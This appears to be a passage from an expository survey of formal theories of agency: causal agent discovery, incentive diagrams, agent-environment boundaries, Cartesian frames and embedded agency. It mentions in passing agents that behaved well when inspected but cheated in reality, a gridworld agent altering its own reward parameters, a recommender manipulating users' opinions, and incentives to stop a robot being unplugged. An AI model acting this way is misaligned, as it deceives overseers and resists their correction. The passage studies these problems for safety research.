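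The compression and causal approaches classify frozen policies differently. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the compression approach favours calling it an agent. Under the causal definition, the network is not an agent without its training process, because it would play the same way if the rules for winning changed. For a thermostat, the mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally short, which is why Dennett considered it the simplest artefact that could support the intentional stance.

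Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the compression measure. First, it cannot identify agents with very few options. The mouse's choice takes one bit to record, and naming a goal would not make the record shorter. Second, it depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

The second objection is weaker if the observer sees the system in many different environments. If a rock stayed the same size in pipes of every width, it would soon be easier to describe as a rock than as an agent. But someone has to supply that variety, and the causal procedure does so by deliberately changing the environment. Compression also works for systems that nobody can experiment on. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out, however, that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small gridworlds.

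Others doubt that there is a fact about whether a system is an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) ignores how a system came about and looks for a consistent interpretation of its internal states as beliefs about a decision problem. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, that all of these interpretations are optional, and that it may be impossible in principle to separate agents from non-agents by their behaviour. The causal procedure leaves less room for interpretation because an experimenter can check whether a policy changes. But it still takes the list of variables as given, and a different list can change which variables it labels as decisions.

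### An actor and its critic

Identifying the wrong agent can make a system look safer than it is. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used an example from reinforcement learning, the actor-critic system, to question whether incentive analysis is reliable. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and learns to make its estimates match the rewards that arrive. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate.

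A plausible diagram treats the critic as the only agent. Its decision is the list of estimates, and its utility increases as the estimate for the chosen action gets closer to the actual reward. The actor's action is a chance node that affects the state of the environment, which affects the reward. In this diagram, no directed path runs from the estimates through the state to the critic's utility, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward. However, the purpose of the system is to bring about states with high reward.

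Suppose going left leads to a state with a reward of 2 and going right leads to one with a reward of 5. An accurate critic estimates 2 for left and 5 for right, so the actor goes right. If the environment changes so that going left leads to a reward of 8, the critic learns to raise its estimate for left to 8, and the actor switches to left. If an experimenter holds the critic's estimates at 2 and 5 despite this change, the actor keeps going right.

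The discovery procedure therefore finds an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy but not to the actor's. The environment influences the actor only through the critic. This influence runs between mechanisms, because the critic shapes what the actor learns to do, and the one-agent diagram leaves it out.

Kenton and colleagues give two replies to Christiano. In the diagram that the procedure produces, the actor and the critic are separate agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is its accuracy. The path test applies only to diagrams with a single agent, so an analyst can't use it to declare the system harmless or to find the incentive. Finding the incentive would require a concept of incentives for several agents that captures the influence the actor and critic exert together, which Kenton and colleagues leave to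 future work.

Their other reply is to draw a coarser diagram, with a single agent that chooses the action and has the reward as its utility. A directed path now runs from the action through the state to the reward, so under the test the agent can have an incentive to control the state. Both diagrams are accurate, but at present only the less detailed one gives a useful answer. Kenton expects that simplifying a diagram this way usually preserves the presence of agency but may change the number of agents.

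### A click model trained on past users

The redrawn recommender diagram, in which the reward is predicted clicks, has a similar problem. The repair works only if the predictions exclude the posts' effect on the user, and the diagram does not show whether they do.

A click model trained on end-of-month data predicts a click rate of 0.8 for polarising posts and 0.5 for plain ones, so the recommender chooses polarising posts. If polarising posts stopped changing anyone's opinions, users would stay moderate and click on these posts at a rate of 0.4. A newly trained click model would predict 0.4, and the recommender would switch to plain posts.

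The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change people's opinions. In the mechanised causal graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism of later opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another from there to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as a sign that the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way. A click model trained on first-day data would predict 0.4 for polarising posts whether or not they changed opinions, so the graph would not contain this path. The ordinary causal influence diagram is the same for both click models.

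They conclude that the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and on the work that applies it, including several papers by members of their own group. If one graph supports two opposite conclusions, the graph alone can't show which is right. Their condition for trusting graph-only analysis is that only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming arrows. The click model breaks this condition because predicted clicks are a utility whose mechanism depends on how users behave. The one-agent drawing of the actor-critic system also breaks it, because the actor is a chance node whose mechanism depends on the critic.

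Causality researchers often assume that mechanisms are independent of one another, which is usually reasonable for physical processes. Altitude, for example, affects air temperature the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. The assumption fails where agents are involved, and Kenton and colleagues warn that it probably fails for sociological data and for data from reinforcement learning agents during training. It also looks doubtful for any system rewarded by a model of human judgement, because that model's rule depends on how the people in its training data judged. An analyst can still draw the mechanisms and look for paths between them, but nobody has yet extended the incentive tests to such graphs.

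Mechanism nodes also clear up an ambiguity in Langlois and Everitt's diagram of overridden actions. Their diagram had an information link from the override to the agent's policy, which could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the new version, the policy depends on the override's mechanism, so the agent can learn how its supervisor tends to intervene but does not know what the supervisor will do this time.

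### Where the procedure fails

Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which the procedure produces the wrong diagram because the first assumption fails. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a robot share a utility. Terminal arrows run from the shared utility's mechanism to both policies, so the procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent. This error is awkward because the design is meant to make the robot defer to the person, and the diagram no longer distinguishes between them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition based on sufficient recall might separate the two.

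In the other example, an agent's utility is not downstream of its decision. Suppose a road authority grits one of two roads each night, and a driver who wants to avoid ice chooses a road each morning without seeing which was gritted. The authority collects a toll on one of the roads. On any given morning, the gritting doesn't affect the toll income, because the driver can't see it. But a policy of always gritting the toll road would attract a driver who knew about it. The authority's policy therefore affects its income through the driver's policy, and no directed path in the ordinary diagram represents this effect.

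The second and third assumptions rule out agents that exploit such a route. The procedure would therefore label the gritting and the toll income as chance nodes and miss the authority. Some learning algorithms may well exploit such a route. The agents trained by evolution strategies, which behaved well when inspected and cheated in reality, also gained from having a policy rather than any single action. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit the route and how to detect them.

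### Carey's assessment

Carey thought *Discovering Agents* did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it in practice. The difficulty is in first dividing a physical system into variables and mechanisms. Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, and said the slot-machine construction was a natural way to make it when the same situation recurs.

Carey, who helped develop the incentive concepts, also gave the wider research programme a mixed review in 2024. Carey thought it had most clearly succeeded in organising the field. For example, worries about user preferences and about training data turned out to be cases of the same problem, and several separate remedies were all path-specific objectives. But only a handful of later projects had tried to use the concepts in practical experiments.

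One reason is that they require causal knowledge that developers often lack. To stop a recommender from manipulating people, its designers need to know either how the system represents the manipulation or how people's preferences would develop without it. Most leading AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive. Jonathan Richens and Everitt have proved that an agent which copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. This offers some hope of extracting the missing knowledge from the system. Carey replies that real systems do not cope with every change, and that whatever they have learned may be spread across millions of weights. Even if developers could extract it, the redesigned system might perform worse than the original.

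Measuring the strength of an incentive would be harder still. The definition of an instrumental control incentive combines what happens under one decision with the value a variable would have had under another, and no experiment can observe both on the same occasion. This does not matter when a graph rules an incentive out, but quantifying an incentive would require extra assumptions or a different definition.

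Carey therefore recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, as the work on shutdown did, instead of developing concepts and then looking for applications. For example, if the problem is how to get AI systems to explain their decisions, response incentives could help identify which observations would influence an optimal system's decision. Researchers would also need to know how much each observation mattered, and whether a system with an incentive to explain itself would be able to.

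## A robot and its gripper: where to draw the line around an agent

The discovery procedure starts from a list of variables, and the choice of those variables partly decides where the agent ends. Suppose a robot arm's program sends its gripper a command to close or to stay open. After a command to close, the gripper closes nine times in ten and otherwise jams open. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it lifts a box and 0 if it doesn't, and it can lift the box only with the gripper closed.

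A modeller can leave the gripper outside the agent. The command is then the decision node, the grip is a chance node, and arrows run from the command to the grip and from the grip to the utility node. The modeller can also count the gripper as part of the agent, which makes the grip the decision node, with a single arrow to the utility node.

| What counts as the agent | Decision | Best policy | Expected utility |
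|---|---|---|---|
| the program | the command | always command "close" | 0.9 |
| the program and the gripper | the grip | always close | 1 |

The real robot lifts the box at most 90% of the time. The second diagram is wrong because an agent can follow any policy at a decision node, including one that closes the gripper every time. To correct the diagram, the modeller has to restrict the agent to policies that close the gripper with probability at most 0.9, but the usual definition of a causal influence diagram has no such restriction.

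The error can lead to wrong predictions about behaviour. Suppose the robot also has a suction pad that lifts the box 95% of the time. With the gripper outside the agent, the diagram correctly predicts that a well-trained robot will use the pad. If the gripper is counted as part of the agent, the diagram predicts that the robot will use the gripper, because it treats the gripper as working 100% of the time.

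The second diagram also omits an incentive. In the first diagram, before the pad is added, the grip has a value of control of 0.1, so the robot could gain from oiling the gripper or from stopping someone who wants to unplug it. In the second, the grip is already the agent's free choice, so the diagram shows no gain from protecting or improving the gripper.

### What an agent can change at will

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors, joints and sensors are usually part of the environment, even though they are part of the robot. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still find its task hard, as a person can with a Rubik's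 cube.

Sutton and Barto also place the reward outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it sits inside the robot. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will. The agent can still affect it through ordinary actions on its environment, as the gridworld agent did when it flipped its reward parameters by walking onto a tile. Placing the reward function outside the agent gives the function its own node, so the diagram can show a path to it.

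Applied strictly, the rule would leave nothing physical inside the agent. A loose wire can stop a command from reaching the gripper, and a fault in a memory chip can change the command before the program sends it, so the modeller has to tolerate some unreliability. If the gripper failed once in a million attempts, treating the grip as a decision would change the expected utility by only a millionth, but it would still remove the node that could show a reason to protect the gripper.

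The line can also be in several places at once. Sutton and Barto describe robots in which one agent's high-level decisions form part of the situation facing a lower-level agent. The line can move over time, too. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. A robot with a new arm might at first observe where its fingers end up, and later treat their position as something it chooses.

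The boundary between a person and a tool is ambiguous in the same way. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Niels Bohr that Anna Harutyunyan took up in her essay *What is an agent?* (2020). Someone feeling their way through a dark room with a firmly held stick seems to touch the furniture with its tip. If they hold it loosely, they feel the stick itself. Harutyunyan argues that a line around the person could plausibly include the stick or leave it out.

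Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, ask what changes if an agent must build its own summary of its situation instead of receiving one. They argue that maximising reward is then not enough and propose a second principle, coherence, which they describe as a resonant coupling between agent and environment. They leave the full theory to later work.

### What changes when the line moves

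The gripper carries out the agent's actions, but the same problem arises with observations. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from images of the screen. A preprocessing step shrinks each image before the learning algorithm uses it. The agent receives the small images if this step belongs to the environment and the original ones if it belongs to the agent. The software is the same either way, but the optimal value function, which gives the best expected total reward after each action in each state, will generally differ because the states differ.

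Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner cannot distinguish the situations and predicts 0.5. If we treat this loss of information as part of the environment, there is only one situation, and 0.5 is its average reward. If we treat it as part of the agent, the correct values are 1 and 0, and the learner is wrong about both. A standard kind of theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under the second, although the learner averages 0.5 under both.

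According to Jiang, value functions, the optimal policy and its expected reward depend on the boundary. So does the Bellman error, which measures how far a set of value estimates is from being consistent from one step to the next. The expected reward of a fixed policy, measured from the start of the task, does not depend on the boundary. Nor does the behaviour of many learning algorithms, once the designer has fixed the set of functions they can learn.

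A simulation of the robot shows why. Suppose a random-number generator decides, independently, whether the gripper and the suction pad would work on each attempt. An agent that sees only the camera image does best by always using the pad, which succeeds 95% of the time. If the modeller counts the generator's internal state among the agent's observations, the agent can predict which tools will work. It then fails only when both tools would fail, so it succeeds 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 99.5% of the time. Always using the pad still succeeds 95% of the time under either description.

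In imitation learning, the expert may have information that the learner lacks. Some game-playing programs plan ahead by copying the computer's memory, trying out moves and then restoring the copy. The copy can include the state of the random-number generator, which effectively gives these planners access to the outcomes of future random events. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate such planners using only the images on the screen. Jiang proves that an expert's demonstrations can be completely useless to a learner with less information.

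In the robot simulation, a learner can do worse by imitating an expert than by ignoring it. An expert that knows the generator's state might use the gripper on the 90% of attempts when it will work, and the pad otherwise. A learner that copies these proportions without knowing the reason for them succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. It would do better to always use the pad, which succeeds with probability 0.95.

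Incentives also depend on the boundary, because their definitions refer to optimal policies. The agent that observes the generator has a response incentive on the gripper's faults, while the agent that sees only the camera image does not. When the first agent observes that only the other tool will work, every optimal policy switches to it.

To fix the theorems, Jiang proposes stating their assumptions using only the functions the learner can represent, averaged over data it could naturally collect. Whether such assumptions hold does not depend on where one draws the line between agent and environment, and data can in principle test them. Jiang does not recommend giving up the older analysis, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

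### Drawing the line through signals

One formal way to draw the boundary is to list the signals that cross it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interface as two finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. An agent is a function that takes any history ending in an observation and gives the probabilities of the next action. An environment is a function that takes any history ending in an action and gives the probabilities of the next observation.

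These definitions are symmetric, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. An interface therefore determines where the boundary is, but not which side of it the agent is on.

"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" suggests that a system is an agent if and only if it has both empowerment and plasticity. Empowerment is the capacity of its actions to influence what it later observes, and plasticity is the capacity of its observations to influence what it later does. The paper also proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If a robot passes this test, its environment must pass too. The test can identify a pair of systems that influence each other, but singling out the robot requires another criterion.

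An interface also gives little information about what happens when the agent's body changes. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, makes this criticism of the standard model in robotics. The model's states are called "external", but they include every position the agent's body can take. If a rod-shaped robot gains a joint, the states, the possible commands and the rules linking them all change, and the model doesn't define how the new versions relate to the old.

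Weinstein's alternative describes the agent and the environment as separate systems that share some variables, with a rule for combining their effects. For instance, physics might determine one force on a ball and the agent another, and the rule adds the two forces. The modeller can then change the agent's body without rewriting the physics. However, Weinstein proves that a system can be divisible into two given parts over single steps but not over two steps at a time, so a boundary between agent and environment that works at one timescale may fail at another.

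### Markov blankets

A second approach is to look for the boundary in patterns of dependence. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the first set independent of everything else. In a causal graph, it normally consists of the first set's direct causes, direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Judea Pearl introduced the term.

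Suppose the robot weighs each box before planning how to lift it. The box's weight affects the scale reading, which affects the lift through the plan, the command and the grip. The weight also affects the lift directly, and a jam also affects the grip.

| Variables inside | Markov blanket |
|---|---|
| plan | scale reading, command |
| plan, command | scale reading, grip, jam |
| plan, command, grip | scale reading, jam, lift, weight |

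Every set of variables in the graph has a blanket, including all three sets in the table. The one in the first row looks like a natural boundary, with a sensor on one side and an action on the other. But a blanket depends on which variables we choose to put inside it, so we can't use it to choose them.

Karl Friston gives Markov blankets a much larger role in the free-energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. He divides a system's blanket, typically something like a cell's membrane, into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. He argues that if a system keeps such a blanket over time, its internal states will look as though they infer the causes of its sensory states. The theory appeals to people who want to describe cells, brains and whole animals in the same way.

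In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that this conflates two ideas. They distinguish a Pearl blanket, which is a feature of a model and can change when the modeller adds or removes a variable, from a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a real boundary between a creature and the world. The mathematics supports claims only about Pearl blankets, so claims about Friston blankets need further assumptions about which variables and which blanket are the right ones.

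In lecture slides, Baltieri, one of Bruineberg's co-authors, adds that the theory technically applies only to stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. This seriously restricts its use for agents that learn. Baltieri also asks whether quantum systems would count as agents under the theory.

A Markov blanket can still be useful even if it requires further assumptions. A biologist may have good reasons to treat a membrane as a cell's boundary, and can use a Markov blanket to work out what follows. But those reasons come from biology, and there are fewer reasons to choose a particular boundary for a robot with a detachable gripper.

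### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 to describe different ways of dividing the same world into an agent and an environment. A frame is a matrix in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. Formally, a frame is a triple (A, E, ·), where the operation · maps each option a in A and each condition e in E to a world a · e.

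Suppose a warning light comes on when the robot's gripper is jammed, so the robot can choose a tool accordingly. There are four possible worlds, w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>4</sub>.

| | Gripper sound | Gripper jammed |
|---|---|---|
| use the gripper | w<sub>1</sub> | w<sub>2</sub> |
| use the pad | w<sub>3</sub> | w<sub>4</sub> |
| use the pad only if the light is on | w<sub>1</sub> | w<sub>4</sub> |
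| use the gripper only if the light is on | w<sub>3</sub> | w<sub>2</sub> |

The agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. The agent controls whether it tries the pad, because the second row always leads to w<sub>3</sub> or w<sub>4</sub> and the first never does. It does not control whether the gripper is jammed, because in every row the gripper is jammed in some columns and not in others.

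The agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact in any way. More exactly, for any two rows a and b, there must be a row that gives the same world as a whenever the fact is true and the same world as b whenever it is false. The four rows above meet this condition for the jam. If the light breaks, the last two rows disappear, and the robot loses the option of using the pad only when the gripper is jammed. An information link in a causal influence diagram also adds policies, but a frame starts with the available policies, and what the agent observes follows from them.

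No agent can both control and observe the same fact. Suppose row a always makes the fact true and row b always makes it false. If the agent could also observe the fact, it would have a row that gives the same result as b when the fact is true and the same result as a when it is false. Such a row cannot exist, because the fact is never true in b's results and never false in a's.

Frames also make the original mistake about the gripper easy to see. Garrabrant defines an operation called internalising, which moves a choice from the environment to the agent. If a modeller internalises the gripper's condition, the two columns become one, and the agent gains rows such as "use the gripper and have it work". The second diagram wrongly gave the robot this power. To include the physical gripper in the agent without letting the agent choose whether the gripper works, the modeller has to keep the faults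 as columns.

A frame contains no probabilities, so it can show that the gripper might jam but not that it jams one time in ten. Exchanging the frame's rows and columns gives another frame, in which the gripper's condition is the agent and the robot's program is the environment. An interface can also be reversed.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues argue that measuring agency always requires such choices. They start from an account by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they present as four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A reference frame, in their sense, settles how to judge each condition.

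Abel and colleagues rely on Jiang and Harutyunyan for the boundary. One could reply that moving the boundary picks out a different system, just as pointing at a different animal would. They accept that the condition about the boundary may be special, but say that their argument does not depend on it alone.

Goals are hard to attribute because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as wanting 20°, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. A reward of zero in every situation is consistent with anything a system does. Ruling out such descriptions requires another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Adaptation raises a similar problem, as it does for language models with fixed weights. Someone has to decide whether a change in output is enough to count as adaptation, or whether the rule that produces the output must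 also change.

*Discovering Agents* illustrates the source of action with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. The paper's discovery procedure labels these variables differently depending on which ones the modeller includes.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
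| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If people started measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. In the first model, this changes the blueprint's mechanism but not the thermometer's mechanism, which is the workshop's way of following blueprints. The second model has no blueprint, so the thermometer's mechanism covers everything that determines which thermometer gets built, including the designer, and that mechanism changes instead. In general, leaving out a utility turns its direct causes into utilities, and leaving out a decision turns its direct effects into decisions.

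The same thing happens with the robot if a modeller leaves out the command. Suppose an experimenter starts rewarding the robot for keeping its gripper open. The share of attempts on which the gripper closes falls from 0.9 to 0, so the procedure labels the grip a decision. It checks only whether the share changes, not whether 0.9 was the best the agent could have done. An analyst who then assumed that the agent chooses freely at this node would again predict a share of 1.

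In these examples, the labels depend on the variables, but the three thermometer models do not contradict one another, since they all describe a designer trying to produce a good thermometer. Abel and colleagues make a stronger claim, that one reasonable list of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. Such cases are easy to construct. If a model of the robot contains only the scale reading and the command, the procedure finds no agent, because the command has no effects in the model. But this model omits everything the robot acts on, which seems a reason to add the missing variables, not to doubt that the robot is an agent.

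Abel and colleagues also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but this does not follow from the need for a frame. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

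The comparison with physics seems even weaker for goals and adaptation, because changing the frame there means changing the standard for what counts as having a goal or adapting. Similarly, two people can agree about everyone's height but disagree about how tall someone must be to count as "tall". This part of the argument may show only that the word "agent" needs a definition.

### Better and worse frames

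One reply to frame-dependence is that some frames predict better than others. Abel and colleagues consider this reply themselves and suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, but say it is not yet clear which rules of this kind are defensible.

If a modeller puts the gripper inside the agent without restricting the agent's policies, the diagram predicts that the robot will never fail to close the gripper, and a single jam refutes this. With the restriction added, this diagram and the one that puts the gripper outside the agent both predict that the gripper will close at a rate of 0.9, so no record of past attempts can distinguish between them.

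An intervention can distinguish a diagram that puts the gripper inside the agent from one that puts it outside. Suppose an engineer fits a new gripper that works 99% of the time. If the gripper is outside the agent, the modeller changes one number and predicts that a retrained robot will switch from the pad to the gripper. If the gripper is inside, the diagram has no variable for the engineer's change, so the modeller has to work out a new restriction from outside the model.

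The best frame still depends on the question. A warehouse manager who wants to know how many boxes the robot will lift today can treat the whole machine as a unit that succeeds 90% of the time. A safety engineer who wants to know whether the robot might resist having its gripper unplugged needs a separate node for the gripper. But once the question is fixed, the robot's behaviour can show that a frame is wrong.

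### Cutting a model and rejoining it

Rules for taking models apart are useful if modellers need different boundaries for different purposes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* provides some. Its models can have root variables, which have no causes and no assigned probabilities. Two models can be joined by a bridge of shared variables, as long as each of these variables is a root in one of the models.

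We can split the robot's model into two parts at the command. The first part contains the program's choice. The second part has the command as a root and also contains the jam, the grip and the utility. We can calculate the value of each command from the second part alone, without any information about the program: 0.9 for "close" and 0 for "stay open". Finding the best command in the first part requires only these two numbers, so if we replace the gripper, we have to replace only the second part of the model.

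Cutting takes more care when both parts contain decisions. According to the paper, an analyst can solve the second part first if the bridge is d-separated from that part's utilities, given the decisions in that part and what the agent observes when making them. If each part has 100 policies and the bridge has two values, the analyst then has to check about 300 cases instead of 10,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The robot's model fails it because the command affects the utility through the grip, but the model is still easy to solve in parts because the second part contains no decisions.

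The bridge must also include everything from the first part that matters in the second. In the paper's example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods, and savings connect the two. If a consumer who spent a lot in the first period gets less enjoyment from the same spending in the second, the bridge must include past spending as well as savings. Likewise, if the robot's gripper wore out with use, a cut between two days' work would need a variable for wear.

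These models can also restrict which actions are available, which offers a way to put the gripper inside the agent. The modeller makes the jam an input to the grip decision and forbids closing when the gripper is jammed. This correctly limits the agent's control, and the best success rate is then 0.9. But it also lets the agent see the jam before choosing, which the real robot can't do because it has no warning light. If the robot also has its suction pad, the agent in this diagram uses the pad only when the gripper is jammed, and succeeds 99.5% of the time. The real robot succeeds 95% of the time.

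The rules for joining models do not specify which part is the agent. All the decisions belong to a single agent, whichever side of the bridge they are on, and the paper leaves models with several agents to future work. Standard models of decisions under partial information place memory inside the agent, and assume that the agent remembers what it needs and updates its beliefs perfectly, without using any resources. The paper instead treats memory as a variable like any other, which makes it part of the world the agent has to manage, much like the gripper. In one example, an agent decides how much to spend, what to record about its income and how accurately to preserve the record, and greater accuracy costs more.

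## An agent inside the world it models, and predicted by it

The robot's program stays on the agent's side wherever a modeller draws the line around the robot. But the program is also physically stored on a chip that can overheat and that other people can read. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what this changes by comparing two imaginary agents.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and his mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her choice is also a fact about that world. Her mind is too small to hold an accurate model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can study and alter herself, and her surroundings can alter her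 too.

Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy an embedded agent and Alexei a dualistic one. Most theories of rational choice describe Alexei.

### AIXI, an agent outside every world it considers

The most complete theory of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate. It gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a 20-bit program gets about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. AIXI drops programs that conflict with its observations, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose all its later actions the same way.

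No program can carry out this calculation, so AIXI is not computable, and its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that AIXI's predictions in such a world may never become accurate. Adding the missing world does not solve the problem, because when one agent adds a second agent's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, and the second agent's hypotheses may not include the new policy.

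AIXI also cannot represent damage to itself. In each of its hypotheses, the actions arrive from outside, so nothing in the environment can affect how AIXI chooses them. It can consider that its observations might stop, because a program can stop producing output. But Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that it cannot predict changes to its own code or memory. A robot built this way could predict that its camera would go dark if it drove into a river, but not that the water would damage the chip that chooses its next move. Orseau and Ring warn that such an agent may take large risks.

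### What fails in a decision diagram

A causal influence diagram suits Alexei better than Emmy, for whom three of its features fail:

- The decision node has no equation, so the agent can give it any value. Emmy's choice already has causes, including her own program.
- The information links are fixed. Emmy can lose a sense or build a new one, and if the world contains a copy of her, it may be unclear which inputs are hers.
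- The agent can reach the utility node only along the arrows in the diagram. Emmy's goals are stored in her own parts, where she or someone else might change them, as the gridworld agent changed its reward parameters.

A modeller can partly repair the last two by adding nodes for the sensors and the reward function. The free decision node is harder to replace. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about money. In a causal influence diagram, setting the decision to "ten" gives $10 and setting it to "five" gives $5, so the agent takes the ten. But if the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is 0. Calculating its expected payoff conditional on taking the five then means dividing 0 by 0.

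Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that makes a worse mistake. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would eventually find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this. According to Löb's theorem, a statement has a proof whenever one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. So P has a proof, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes the five.

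Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having the agent take the five in response to a proof and the ten by default. The more general danger is that an agent that wrongly expects an option to be bad never tries it, and so may never correct the mistake.

A free decision node prevents this error by cutting the choice off from its causes. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) accept that treating an action as a single node may be a good practical shortcut, but doubt that it always identifies the best action.

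### Choosing only the first program

Orseau and Ring evaluate whole programs rather than actions, so they avoid asking what an embedded agent could have done instead. They build their definition in two stages. In the first, space embedding, the environment holds the agent's code and memory. At each step the agent proposes the program it will run next, but the environment determines which program it runs. A separate computer still does the agent's computing, however long that takes. In the second, space-time embedding, the environment does this computing as well, so the agent has only the time and memory that the environment provides.

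Let π<sub>t</sub> be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, and let ρ give the probability of those contents after a given history. The value of a history is

V(π<sub>1:t−1</sub>) = Σ<sub>π<sub>t</sub></sub> ρ(π<sub>t</sub> | π<sub>1:t−1</sub>) [γ<sub>t</sub> u(π<sub>1:t</sub>) + V(π<sub>1:t</sub>)],

where u is the utility and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight of step t. The equation contains no separate actions or observations. The best agent is the initial program π<sub>1</sub>, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. A causal influence diagram of this problem would have one decision, the choice of π<sub>1</sub>, and the programmers would make it.

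Their example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The agent is a pattern of cells, and it receives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as one part of it, its "heart", survives. Suppose moving patterns called gliders destroy an unprotected heart with probability 0.1 at each step, so that it lasts 10 steps on average. A pattern that dodges half of the gliders lasts 20 steps on average and is a better agent, even if nothing inside it represents the goal of survival.

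If the environment can read the agent's code, no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1.

The definition is also hard to use for analysing incentives. Orseau and Ring concede that it makes reasoning about an agent's actions less explicit, and that people know far too little about ρ, which describes the whole universe. The boundary may not last either, because the pattern can drift away from its original cells. π<sub>t</sub> is then just the part of the world that the utility function depends on.

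### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues keep actions and observations, but their agent predicts both. They define a universe as a probability distribution over the entire history of an agent's actions, observations and rewards, so a universe describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent assigns probabilities to many universes and updates these probabilities based on its own actions as well as its observations. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, treating each possible action as evidence about which universe it is in.

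This requires every action to have a probability above zero, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. This requirement prevents the division by zero in the choice between the two notes.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory.

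Suppose the agent thinks its opponent is a copy of itself with probability α, and otherwise an unrelated player who cooperates with probability q. A copy will do whatever the agent does. Cooperating is therefore worth 2α + 2(1 − α)q, and defecting is worth α + (1 − α)(1 + 2q). The difference is 2α − 1, so cooperating is better whenever α is above one half, regardless of q.

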